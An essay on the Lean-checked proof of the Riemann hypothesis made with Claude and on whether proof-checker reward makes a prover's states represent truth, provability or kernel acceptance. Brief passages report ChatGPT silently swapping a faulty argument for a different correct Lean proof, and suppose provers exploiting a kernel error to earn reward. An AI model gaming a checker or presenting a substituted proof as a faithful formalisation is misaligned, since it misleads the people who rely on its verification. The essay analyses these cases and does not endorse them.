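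Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He had worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He published no conventional paper. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the Lean code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files and also proves a generalisation of the hypothesis to a family of related functions. Some newspapers reported that the proof ran to 250,000 pages, a figure Alpöge later called a joke, as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports. He conceded that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

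Nobody can read that much code, so confidence in the result depends on other checks. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, describes four such checks.

#### The statement

Mathlib already contained a formal version of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, present along with the theory of the zeta function. It takes a few lines:

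```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

This means that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes s = 1 because Mathlib assigns a value to ζ(1), as it does to 1/0, although both are undefined in ordinary mathematics.

Getting such a definition right takes care. If somebody had defined ζ(s) for every s by the infinite sum alone, the "hypothesis" would have a short refutation. Mathlib assigns the value 0 to a sum that does not converge, and the sum does not converge at s = 1/4, so ζ(1/4) would be 0 even though 1/4 is not 1/2. Lean would be right to accept this refutation, but it would have no bearing on Riemann's question. Lean's manual warns that a check means something only if the formal statement matches what people intend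 by it. No kernel can test this, so the communities rely on experts in Lean and number theory, who vetted the definition before anyone had a proof.

#### The code

The second check was that the library compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof file. A project can compile without errors even if the build leaves out the file that contains the main theorem, so the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks authors to confirm that the build includes that file and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms.

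The third was that the theorem in Alpöge's library is the one in Mathlib. In a library of this size, a theorem could have a famous name but state something else. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matches the theorem Alpöge proved. So anyone who wants to know what he proved can read Mathlib's definitions instead of the library's 17 million lines.

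The fourth was that the proof is valid. Checkers ran on the raw proof file, which contains no program that could interfere with them. Lean's official kernel accepted the proof, as did several checkers that other people had written in different languages. According to Head Topics, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland found that the checker nanoda took about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, took just over three. A third, lean4lean, at first reached its computation limit on five files and accepted them after he raised the limit. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks independently and found no errors.

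#### Checkers with a correctness proof

Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all these programs have unnoticed errors at once. That is conceivable, since two checkers both accepted Kumar's file in the Collatz case. But for con-leche and another checker, con-ron, there are formal correctness proofs, which show relative to set theory that neither program would ever pass an invalid proof. If such a correctness proof is right, the checker cannot have an error like the one in Lean's kernel.

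The phrase "relative to set theory" is unavoidable. Suppose a checker, given enough time, accepts every proof in Lean's theory. Proving that it never accepts False then also proves that Lean's theory is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, Lean's theory cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so the correctness proof has to assume something stronger. ZFC plus the axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals would be enough.

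The program that checked con-leche's correctness proof could itself contain an error. That error would cast doubt on Alpöge's theorem only if it had let through a false claim about con-leche, and if con-leche, the official kernel and the other checkers had all gone wrong on this particular file. It is reasonable to conclude that Lean's theory derives the Riemann hypothesis.

### From derivable to true

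The hypothesis is about complex numbers, but it is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers. In 2002 the American mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias published a proof that the hypothesis holds exactly when every whole number n from 1 on satisfies a certain inequality. Let H be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The inequality is that the sum of n's divisors is at most

H + exp(H) · log(H),

where exp(H) is the number e raised to the power H and log is the natural logarithm.

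For n = 12, the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28. H is about 3.1032, exp(H) about 22.269 and log(H) about 1.1324. Multiplying the last two gives about 25.22, and adding H gives a limit of about 28.32, so 12 satisfies the inequality by only 0.32. The prime 7 is far below its limit, since its divisors add up to 8 and the limit is about 15.33. Any counterexample would need unusually many small divisors.

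Showing that this is a Π1 sentence takes some care, because a machine can calculate the bound on the right-hand side only to some number of decimal places and might not be able to tell whether two very close values are equal. But if the sum of the divisors were greater than the bound, enough places would reveal it. The test therefore takes a pair of numbers, n and k. It calculates the bound for n to k decimal places and checks that the sum of n's divisors does not exceed it by more than the possible rounding error. This calculation always ends, and the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when every pair passes. Since one number can encode a pair, the claim has the Π1 form.

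Lagarias's proof uses ordinary analysis, and Lean's theory is easily strong enough for that. So if the theory proves the Riemann hypothesis, it also proves the Π1 sentence that every pair passes the test. A consistent theory of this kind proves only true Π1 sentences. If Lean's theory is consistent and proves the hypothesis, then every pair passes, and the hypothesis is true by Lagarias's theorem.

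This argument does not assume that inaccessible cardinals exist, although Lean's theory is as strong as set theory with any finite number of them. Someone who thinks these cardinals are fictional can still accept the result, provided Lean's theory is consistent. Hilbert hoped to justify infinitary mathematics in this way. Conversely, if anyone finds a number that violates Lagarias's inequality, then either all the checkers were wrong or Lean's theory is inconsistent.

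A genuine Lean proof of the Collatz conjecture would require more trust. The conjecture as stated is a Π2 statement, because it claims that for every starting number there is a number of steps that leads to 1. A Lean proof would establish its truth only if the theory proves no false Σ1 sentence. A genuine disproof that named a starting number would need only consistency, since "this number never reaches 1" is a Π1 claim. A disproof that showed such a number exists without identifying it would require that the theory prove no false Σ2 sentence.

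So if Lean's theory is consistent, a model that treats the Riemann hypothesis as settled is right whether its state represents truth or provability.

### The Lean proof and the written proof

Alpöge released only Lean code, whereas OpenAI had released both Lean code and a paper in September 2026, when it announced a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. These equations describe the flow of fluids, and the problem is whether a smooth flow must stay smooth forever. OpenAI argues in its paper that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, and it described the Lean code as a formalisation of the paper's results.

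Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with its Lean proof and found that the proof does not follow the paper. In one place, the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the corresponding Lean theorems use m + 5. The Lean bound is weaker and comes from summing a different infinite series. In another place, concerning the fluid's pressure, the Lean bound contains a quantity missing from the paper's bound and is proved by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof gives no assurance that the paper is right, though they do not claim that it is wrong.

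In a small experiment, they gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the proof factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When asked to turn this argument into Lean, ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted it, and anyone who took the result as a check on the original argument would have been misled.

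The procedure makes such substitutions likely. A model writes a Lean proof using the written proof as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it. Neither this loop nor a reward based on Lean's acceptance tests whether the reasoning is still the same. If the written argument contains an error, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, though not the one in the paper, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. If the formal statement is faithful, this mismatch does not undermine the main theorem. The paper's intermediate results are less secure. A mathematician who wants to use the bound with m + 4 derivatives has only the paper's argument for it and has to check that in the usual way.

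Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, so no program can always get it right. Part of the reason is that whether a phrase makes sense can depend on unsolved mathematics. For example, "the largest twin prime" refers to a number only if the twin prime conjecture is false. This worst-case result does not show that a careful translator must fail on an actual paper. People translating by hand face the same ambiguities.

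### Understanding the Riemann proof

Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no written version that could differ from the code, but mathematicians want one. Alpöge says he does not yet understand all the arguments. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team compressed the code to about 76,000 lines and called it correct. On the day of the announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo released a separate 900-page draft proof, written without AI. He describes it as incomplete, and mathematicians are still reading it. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was "super excited" by the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, according to *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026).

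The checkers have checked only the Lean version of the proof, so any readable account of it will need the same scrutiny as OpenAI's paper. Such an account might also contain a simpler argument, which people could formalise separately.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. Its conditions include publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), issued on 4 December, calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but treats "rigorous human understanding" of the proof as still to come. It says that the rules rest on two concerns, correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. The Lean checks bear on correctness. Acceptance through understanding requires more than truth, since a person can have excellent reason to believe a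 theorem without knowing why it holds. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

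## Whether the reward fixes "provable" or "true" as the content of a model's states

The truth and provability readings agree about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so that example does not help in choosing between them. The choice depends on what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. According to the content premise, a state represents the condition that explains the success it brought. Philosophers have worked on this idea since the 1920s, and the main difficulty they found applies directly to checker reward.

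### Content as the condition for success

In 1927 the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a chicken that refuses a kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Refusing is useful exactly when the caterpillars are poisonous, so Ramsey was willing to say that the chicken believes they are. J. T. Whyte made this a general theory in 1990. On his account, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that acting on the belief gets you what you want. If you want food and go to the fridge because of some belief, you succeed if there is food in the fridge, so your belief is that there is food in the fridge.

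David Papineau, in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, points out that this explains true belief in terms of satisfied desire, but a desire also represents what would satisfy it. On his account, a desire represents the result for which a selection process favoured it, and a belief represents the condition under which the actions it prompts bring about desired results. The selection can be evolution or individual learning, as when a pigeon learns to press a bar for food.

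The history also lets Papineau account for useful false beliefs. A soldier who wrongly believes that he will come through unhurt may fight better, and evolution may have favoured such beliefs for that reason. Papineau calls this a special purpose, separate from the belief's normal purpose of getting the soldier what he wants. If he wants above all to stay unhurt, the belief serves its normal purpose only if it is true.

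In Ruth Millikan's theory, what a message represents depends on how it is used. One of her examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), is the beaver that slaps the water with its tail, which makes nearby beavers dive. Diving helped beavers survive when there was danger, so the splash represents danger at that place and time. Papineau's later paper *Teleosemantics* gives a similar account of vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls represent leopards, eagles and snakes because those are the dangers that make the responses appropriate.

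Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory adds that a system must reach its outcome from a range of inputs and circumstances, and that its internal parts must relate to the world in a way the system can use. A part may carry information about a feature of the world, or the relations among the parts may mirror relations among things outside the system.

Training with checker reward fits these theories well. The outcome is an accepted proof, the prover reaches it starting from many different statements, and training preserves whatever helped to produce it. But Papineau left open whether his account covers mathematical beliefs, which pose a problem because mathematical truths hold in all circumstances. Whenever 17 + 18 = 35, there are also infinitely many primes, so either fact could count as the condition for acting successfully on the belief about the sum. Papineau faced the same problem with the belief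 that snow is white, which succeeds "if and only if grass is green", since snow is always white and grass is always green. He answered that a belief has components, such as the concepts *snow* and *white*, and that each component contributes to the success of many beliefs. The truth condition of a whole belief is built from those contributions. For the sum, the components would be the concepts of 17, 18, 35, addition and equality.

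### Several conditions behind the same success

Jerry Fodor's *disjunction problem* began as an objection to the simple theory that a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and thinks "cat". A fox caused the thought, so according to the theory, its content is "a cat or a small fox", and Joan cannot have been wrong. Selection theories allow for error, because a state can fail to do what it was selected for, but they have a related problem.

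Fred Dretske's example is a bacterium that lives in sediment with little oxygen. Tiny magnets inside it point towards magnetic north, which in its habitat also leads down to the sediment. The magnets could represent the direction of low oxygen or merely the direction of magnetic north. The two directions coincided throughout the bacterium's evolution, so selection for following one was also selection for following the other. If someone uses a bar magnet to lead the bacterium up to its death, its own magnets have failed if they represent the direction of low oxygen, but not if they represent magnetic north.

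Philosophers also disagree about what a frog's brain represents when the frog snaps at a fly. Millikan's theory implies that it represents frog food, because food is what helped frogs survive. Karen Neander argued that it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's eyes respond to those features and cannot detect nutrition. *The Excesses of Teleosemantics* (2020) concludes that selection cannot fix content at all, because a history of success typically depends on more conditions than the thought could be about. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) argues that success theories without selection are no better off, because attempts to repair them have left problems unsolved.

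Saul Kripke raised a similar difficulty about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Let "quus" be the operation that agrees with "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both operations. Kripke's sceptic argues that nothing in those answers makes it true that she meant "plus" and should now answer 125, not 5, to 68 + 57.

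### What rewarded statements have in common

When a model earns a reward for proving 17 + 18 = 35, Lean has accepted the proof, the statement is provable in Lean's theory and in Mizar's stronger theory, and it is true. All four conditions hold for every rewarded statement about whole numbers if the kernel follows Lean's theory and that theory proves only truths about numbers. In general, though, some of the conditions can hold without the others, as the table shows, assuming Mizar's theory is consistent.

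| Statement | Accepted by Lean | Derivable in Lean's theory | Derivable in Mizar's theory | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 18 = 35 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 17 + 18 = 36, "proved" with the kernel error of July 2026 | Yes, until the fix | No | No | No |
| Every even number from 4 to a googolplex is a sum of two primes | No proof so far | Exactly if true | Exactly if true | Unknown |
| Lean's theory is consistent | No | No | Yes | Yes |

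The third statement comes from *The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2021). A finite calculation would settle the claim, but a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, so nobody could carry it out.

With a correct kernel, only statements that are both true and derivable in Lean's theory earn rewards, so the reward does not favor either "true" or "derivable" as the content of the model's states. It also fits narrower conditions, such as "has a proof that Lean can check in fifteen seconds". As with "plus" and "quus", past successes are consistent with all these candidates, so a defender of the provability reading needs to rule out both truth and the narrower conditions.

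"Derivable in something stronger" is not a workable alternative to "provable" and "true". If it refers to one system, such as Mizar's theory, it is still a provability reading, but with a checker that played no part in the training. If it means "derivable in some system", every statement qualifies, because anyone can add any statement as an axiom. A better version is "derivable in some system that proves only truths about numbers", but the arithmetical sentences that satisfy it are exactly the true ones, since PA plus a true sentence is such a system and derives that sentence.

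### Which condition explains the reward?

I think the best argument for the provability reading is that explaining a reward takes more than finding a condition that happens to hold when the reward is given. A model earns a point because a proof exists and the model wrote it. If a statement is true but underivable, no honest attempt will succeed, and if a falsehood is derivable in the theory, a model can earn points for proving it. So the reward depends on derivability, not truth.

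But the same reasoning favours "accepted" over "derivable". Under Kim and Yun's time limit, a derivable statement could go unrewarded, and with the kernel error of July 2026, an underivable one could have been rewarded. Only acceptance always matches the reward, just as only the magnetic field always matches the bacterium's movements.

A thought experiment by Paul Pietroski suggests how to test what a prover's states track. Imaginary creatures called kimu like the sight of red, which draws them up a hill each morning, out of reach of predators called snorf. This keeps them alive, but they would also walk towards a red flag planted among the snorf. Pietroski concludes that they represent red and not safety. Similarly, if a prover exploits a kernel error whenever it finds one, that is evidence that its states track acceptance by the kernel. If it passes up the exploit without having been trained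 to avoid it, that is some evidence that its states track derivability or truth.

Dretske suggested how a state could represent something more distant than the nearest condition. If a creature can learn any number of new ways to detect one distant feature, its state represents that feature and no particular signal. Derivability in Lean's theory is what the official kernel, nanoda and con-leche have in common, so a model that could learn from any of them might represent derivability. By the same argument, if a model can also learn from Mizar, from answer keys and from reports of people counting things, the common feature is truth. How distant a condition the model represents depends on how many kinds of evidence it can learn from, and general models learn from many kinds.

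Truth also explains some of the rewards more directly than this suggests. Lean's theory derives 17 + 18 = 35 because its rules for numbers calculate correctly and 17 and 18 make 35. The link is looser for a statement such as the Riemann hypothesis, because such a statement can be true without following from Lean's axioms, and a proof of it guarantees its truth only because the theory is sound. Millikan's theory of content involves a similar background condition. Catching flies helped frogs survive only when they also had oxygen, but her defenders leave oxygen out of the content of the frog's visual state because it is present whether or not that state occurs. The soundness of Lean's theory likewise holds whatever the model is thinking about, so we can rely on it in the explanation without including it in the content.

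### Which content is simpler?

Whether simplicity favors "provable" or "true" depends on how one measures it, whereas most people would say that Kripke's adder meant "plus" because it is the simpler rule. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) notes that deciding whether arbitrary statements are true is typically harder than deciding whether they are provable.

This makes the set of derivable sentences simpler than the set of truths, but the truth reading does not require a model to have a definition of truth. On that reading, the model's state about 17 + 18 = 35 represents only that 17 and 18 make 35. In *Goedel*, part of a mailing-list discussion about whether Goldbach's conjecture might be true but unprovable, Torkel Franzén (2000) similarly says that "Goldbach's conjecture is true" is equivalent to the conjecture itself. To represent that Lean's theory derives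 the sum, a state would have to represent the sum and also Lean's axioms and rules. So for each particular statement, the truth reading gives the state simpler content.

I would give this only modest weight, since nothing guarantees that training produces states with the simplest available content. The difference between "provable" and "true" is also easy to overlook in practice. *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) describes mathematics as generalising over the set of provable statements, and describes the desired ability as guessing whether a statement is true without seeing a proof. Those are different targets, though they give the same answer on every statement that a proof checker has settled.

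### Using a result outside the checker

If the use of a state fixes its content, as Millikan and Papineau hold, it matters what a model does with a result after training. Suppose a prover was trained with a checker for PA alone and now runs an online service that checks whether each text people send is a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. The program replies "no" and stops if the text is not such a proof, but a design mistake makes it run forever if the text is one.

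If PA is consistent, the program stops on every text, but PA cannot prove this because the claim is equivalent to PA's consistency. Goodstein's process gives another program of this kind, but most of its runs would take too long to finish in practice. Suppose the prover treats "the program always stops" as settled, so it sets no time limit, and the service never hangs. The service succeeds because the program does always stop. Its success cannot be explained by PA deriving that the program always stops, because PA does not derive it.

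A defender can reply that nobody uses the general claim all at once. The service has handled perhaps a million texts, and for each of them PA proves that the program stops, because a completed run is a finite calculation. The fact that PA proves each of these statements explains everything that happened.

That is right about the past runs, but the prover made a single decision before it knew which texts would arrive, and the decision was good because the program stops on all of them. The defender can restate this reason as "for every text, PA derives that the program stops on it". Since PA derives that a run stops exactly when it does stop, this is equivalent to saying that the program stops on every text. The restatement uses derivability only for the individual runs, and "for every text" keeps its ordinary meaning.

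Physics has more examples. *The Complexity of Proving Chaoticity and the Church-Turing Thesis* (2010) associates Π1 statements, including Goldbach's conjecture, with idealised mechanical systems that are chaotic if the corresponding statements are true. Infinitely many of these systems are chaotic, but ZFC cannot prove that they are. Anyone planning around such a system's behaviour depends on whether the corresponding statement is true.

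These examples show what would make "true" a better description of a state's content than "provable", but not that checker reward could produce such a state. The PA checker never rewards the general claim about the service, so the prover would have to arrive at it some other way, perhaps by generalising from many proofs about individual texts.

### A test with Goldbach's conjecture

A proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent would also show that it is true. This idea predates Gödel's theorems. *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"* (Podnieks, 1998) quotes Paul Lévy, who wrote in 1926 that Fermat's last theorem might be unprovable but that nobody would ever prove it unprovable. Such a proof would establish the theorem. By contrast, Lévy could imagine a proof that we shall never know whether Euler's constant, the limit of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n minus the logarithm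 of n, is the solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

Suppose we ask a model whether this inference is valid: "If Goldbach's conjecture is independent of Lean's theory, then every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes." Read literally, it is. But if the second half means that Lean's theory derives the conjecture, the sentence becomes "if Lean's theory neither derives nor refutes the conjecture, it derives it", which is absurd. A model that uses the inference correctly therefore does not take the second half to mean "derivable in Lean's theory".

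A defender can avoid the absurdity by putting "Lean's theory derives" in front of the whole conditional. The resulting claim is true, because Lean's theory can formalize the argument. But suppose an expert then tells the model that the conjecture is independent of Lean's theory, and the model concludes that the conjecture holds. On the truth reading, the model holds two compatible claims, that the conjecture is independent and that it is true. On the defender's version, the model also represents that Lean's theory derives the conjecture's independence, which by the second incompleteness theorem is possible only if the theory is inconsistent. The defender then has to attribute an error to a model that reasoned as a good mathematician would. Also, the conjecture keeps its ordinary meaning inside the conditional in this version, so "derivable" is added to complete sentences and is not what those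 sentences mean.

A correct answer could come from memory, since Wolfram Science explains the argument and The Irish Times' *Goldbach's conjecture* has the subtitle "if it's unprovable, it must be true". A better test would use Π1 statements that nobody has written about and mix in the twin prime conjecture and the continuum hypothesis, for which the inference fails. A model that accepts the inference in every case has probably memorized it without learning when it applies. The test could also ask for a prediction, such as whether a search for a counterexample will ever stop.

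Even if a model does well on new cases, its states might represent "provable by any correct means" rather than "true". The textbook *Commutative algebra* (2016) adopts the constructive position that "asserting means proving" and does not treat Goldbach's conjecture as true or false in advance. A constructive mathematician can still infer the conjecture from the fact that Lean's theory does not refute it. Each even number can be checked in finitely many steps, and if any check failed, Lean's theory could refute the conjecture. So if the theory does not refute it, every check succeeds.

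A model's failure is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect weak logical ability or philosophical doubts. For example, when the philosopher Charles Silver put the argument to Hartry Field, Field (1998) replied that it is correct if "finite" and "natural number" have determinate meanings. If they don't, the conjecture could hold for every genuine number without the general claim being determinately true.

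In his discussion with Franzén, Vladimir Kanovei went further and allowed only three meanings for "Goldbach's conjecture is true": that someone has correctly proved it, that it is a physical fact, or that a sacred text says so (Kanovei 2000, in *Goedel*). He found no acceptable sense for the remark that the conjecture might be true but unprovable in ZFC. Franzén compared the remark to "Even if John is at home, he will not necessarily answer the phone", and Kanovei called Franzén's version mathematically meaningless. These views are weak evidence that Kanovei, a working mathematician, meant "provable in ZFC" whenever he said that a number was even. A model's remarks about truth and proof are similarly weak evidence of what it represents when it does arithmetic.

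### What human text adds

Nearly all models that write Lean proofs first learned to predict human text. That text includes arguments like the one between Franzén and Kanovei, and a model has to use "true" and "provable" differently to predict them well. It also includes receipts, measurements and recipes. To predict the total on a receipt for £17 and £18, a model has to get the sum right, and whether the sum is derivable in Lean's theory doesn't affect whether the prediction is correct.

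In pretraining, however, a model learns to predict what people write, including their mistakes, so a state about p might represent only that people tend to say p. For simple arithmetic, people mostly write what is true because they count and calculate, but "true" and "people tend to say it" fit the same successes. Pretraining therefore weakens the case for "derivable in Lean's theory" more than it strengthens the case for "true".

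Deference to other speakers may help more. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that what people believe can depend on how their community uses words. In his best-known example, a patient thinks that he has arthritis in his thigh. Doctors use "arthritis" only for diseases of the joints, so the patient has a false belief about arthritis rather than a true belief about an ailment he has defined himself. A model that talks with people about prime numbers and accepts their corrections might likewise mean what they mean by "prime" and "every number".

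One can object that the patient intends to speak the same language as his doctor, whereas a model may only have a habit of matching how people use words. It is an open question whether that habit is enough for deference. Deference also does not extend to states that have no counterpart in shared language, such as AlphaProof's estimate of the work remaining in a search. Nor can it make the meaning of a model's words more definite than the meaning of human words.

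### Experiments on models

There seems to be no published experiment on how language models treat statements they can identify as independent, or on whether a model's internal states distinguish mathematical truth from derivability. The closest work uses *probes* to look for a general representation of truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes the method, in which researchers record the numbers inside one layer of a model at the end of each of many statements, then train a simple classifier on these numbers to tell true statements from false ones.

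In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that simple true and false factual statements separated along a straight line in the model's internal space, and that probes trained on one set of statements worked on others. Altering the internal numbers during processing made the model treat false statements as true and vice versa. They concluded that large enough models represent the truth of factual statements. Bürger and colleagues (2024) reached 94% accuracy on unambiguous statements from layer 12 of the small model Llama-3-8B, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe, training on 80% of the statements and testing on the rest. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers of every model, and simple linear probes did better than a small neural network.

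Marks and Tegmark's intervention is the most informative of these results because it shows that the model uses what the probe detects. But the disjunction problem arises again, because true factual statements are also generally accepted, and training a probe on the label "true" or the label "generally accepted" would produce much the same probe. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that other researchers have found probes failing to generalise in basic ways.

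Researchers have better evidence about the components of arithmetical beliefs. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) reports that linear probes can extract the values of numbers from a model's internal states. If relations among those states also mirror relations among numbers, the states would satisfy Shea's requirement and be natural building blocks for the contents that Papineau describes.

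A more direct experiment would train a prover from scratch, without human text, using a checker for PA. Researchers could then train a probe to separate statements that PA proves from statements that it refutes, and apply it to statements that PA leaves open but Lean's theory proves, such as "PA is consistent", and to their negations. Cheng notes that the known independent statements from ordinary mathematics, such as Paris and Harrington's colouring theorem, stay independent when the consistency of PA is added as an axiom, so the test could include statements of different strengths. If the probe consistently rated the true statements above their negations, that would favour truth as the content of the model's states, since PA proves neither. If it rated them alike, that would fit provability, but also a model that could not process such complicated statements.

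### The three premises

The *reward premise* is false for general models, which also learn in other ways, and only roughly right for specialised provers. Strictly, the reward reinforces the steps of a proof. A model can earn full reward for a proof by contradiction even though it reasons from a false assumption, because each step requires only that the assumption be available at that point. The reward therefore shapes the model's states about what it can use in a proof more directly than its states about what is true.

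The *content premise* has support, but the theories behind it do not yet cover mathematics, and they apply most easily to firm beliefs. According to *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014), someone who gives p a 50% chance may take a free bet that pays out if p is false, so their success does not require p to be true. Similarly, a prover that is unsure of a statement and divides its attempts between proof and disproof can succeed when the statement is false.

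Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin reject the premise more thoroughly, arguing that a history of selection explains only a relation to the world that falls short of genuine content. In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2022) reply that this objection combines two separate criteria, that a state can be true or false and that it represents things under one description and not another. They say the objection succeeds only if selection theories must meet both. If Hutto and Myin are right, the argument for the provability reading fails, and so does any argument from success in training for the truth reading.

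The *gap premise* is true of arithmetic if Lean's theory is consistent, but it does not help the argument, because no statement in the gap earns a reward. The content premise concerns only successes, and in every success with a correct kernel the statement is both derivable and true. The three premises therefore do not imply that the state represents only derivability. The defender could add a fourth premise, that a state represents the condition on which the reward most directly depends, but that condition is acceptance rather than derivability.

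The provability reading is most plausible for a prover that learned only from one checker's verdicts and whose results nobody uses for anything else. Even for this prover, the reward does not settle whether its states represent that a statement is true, that it is provable in Lean's theory, or that Lean will accept it. The states may represent none of these in particular.
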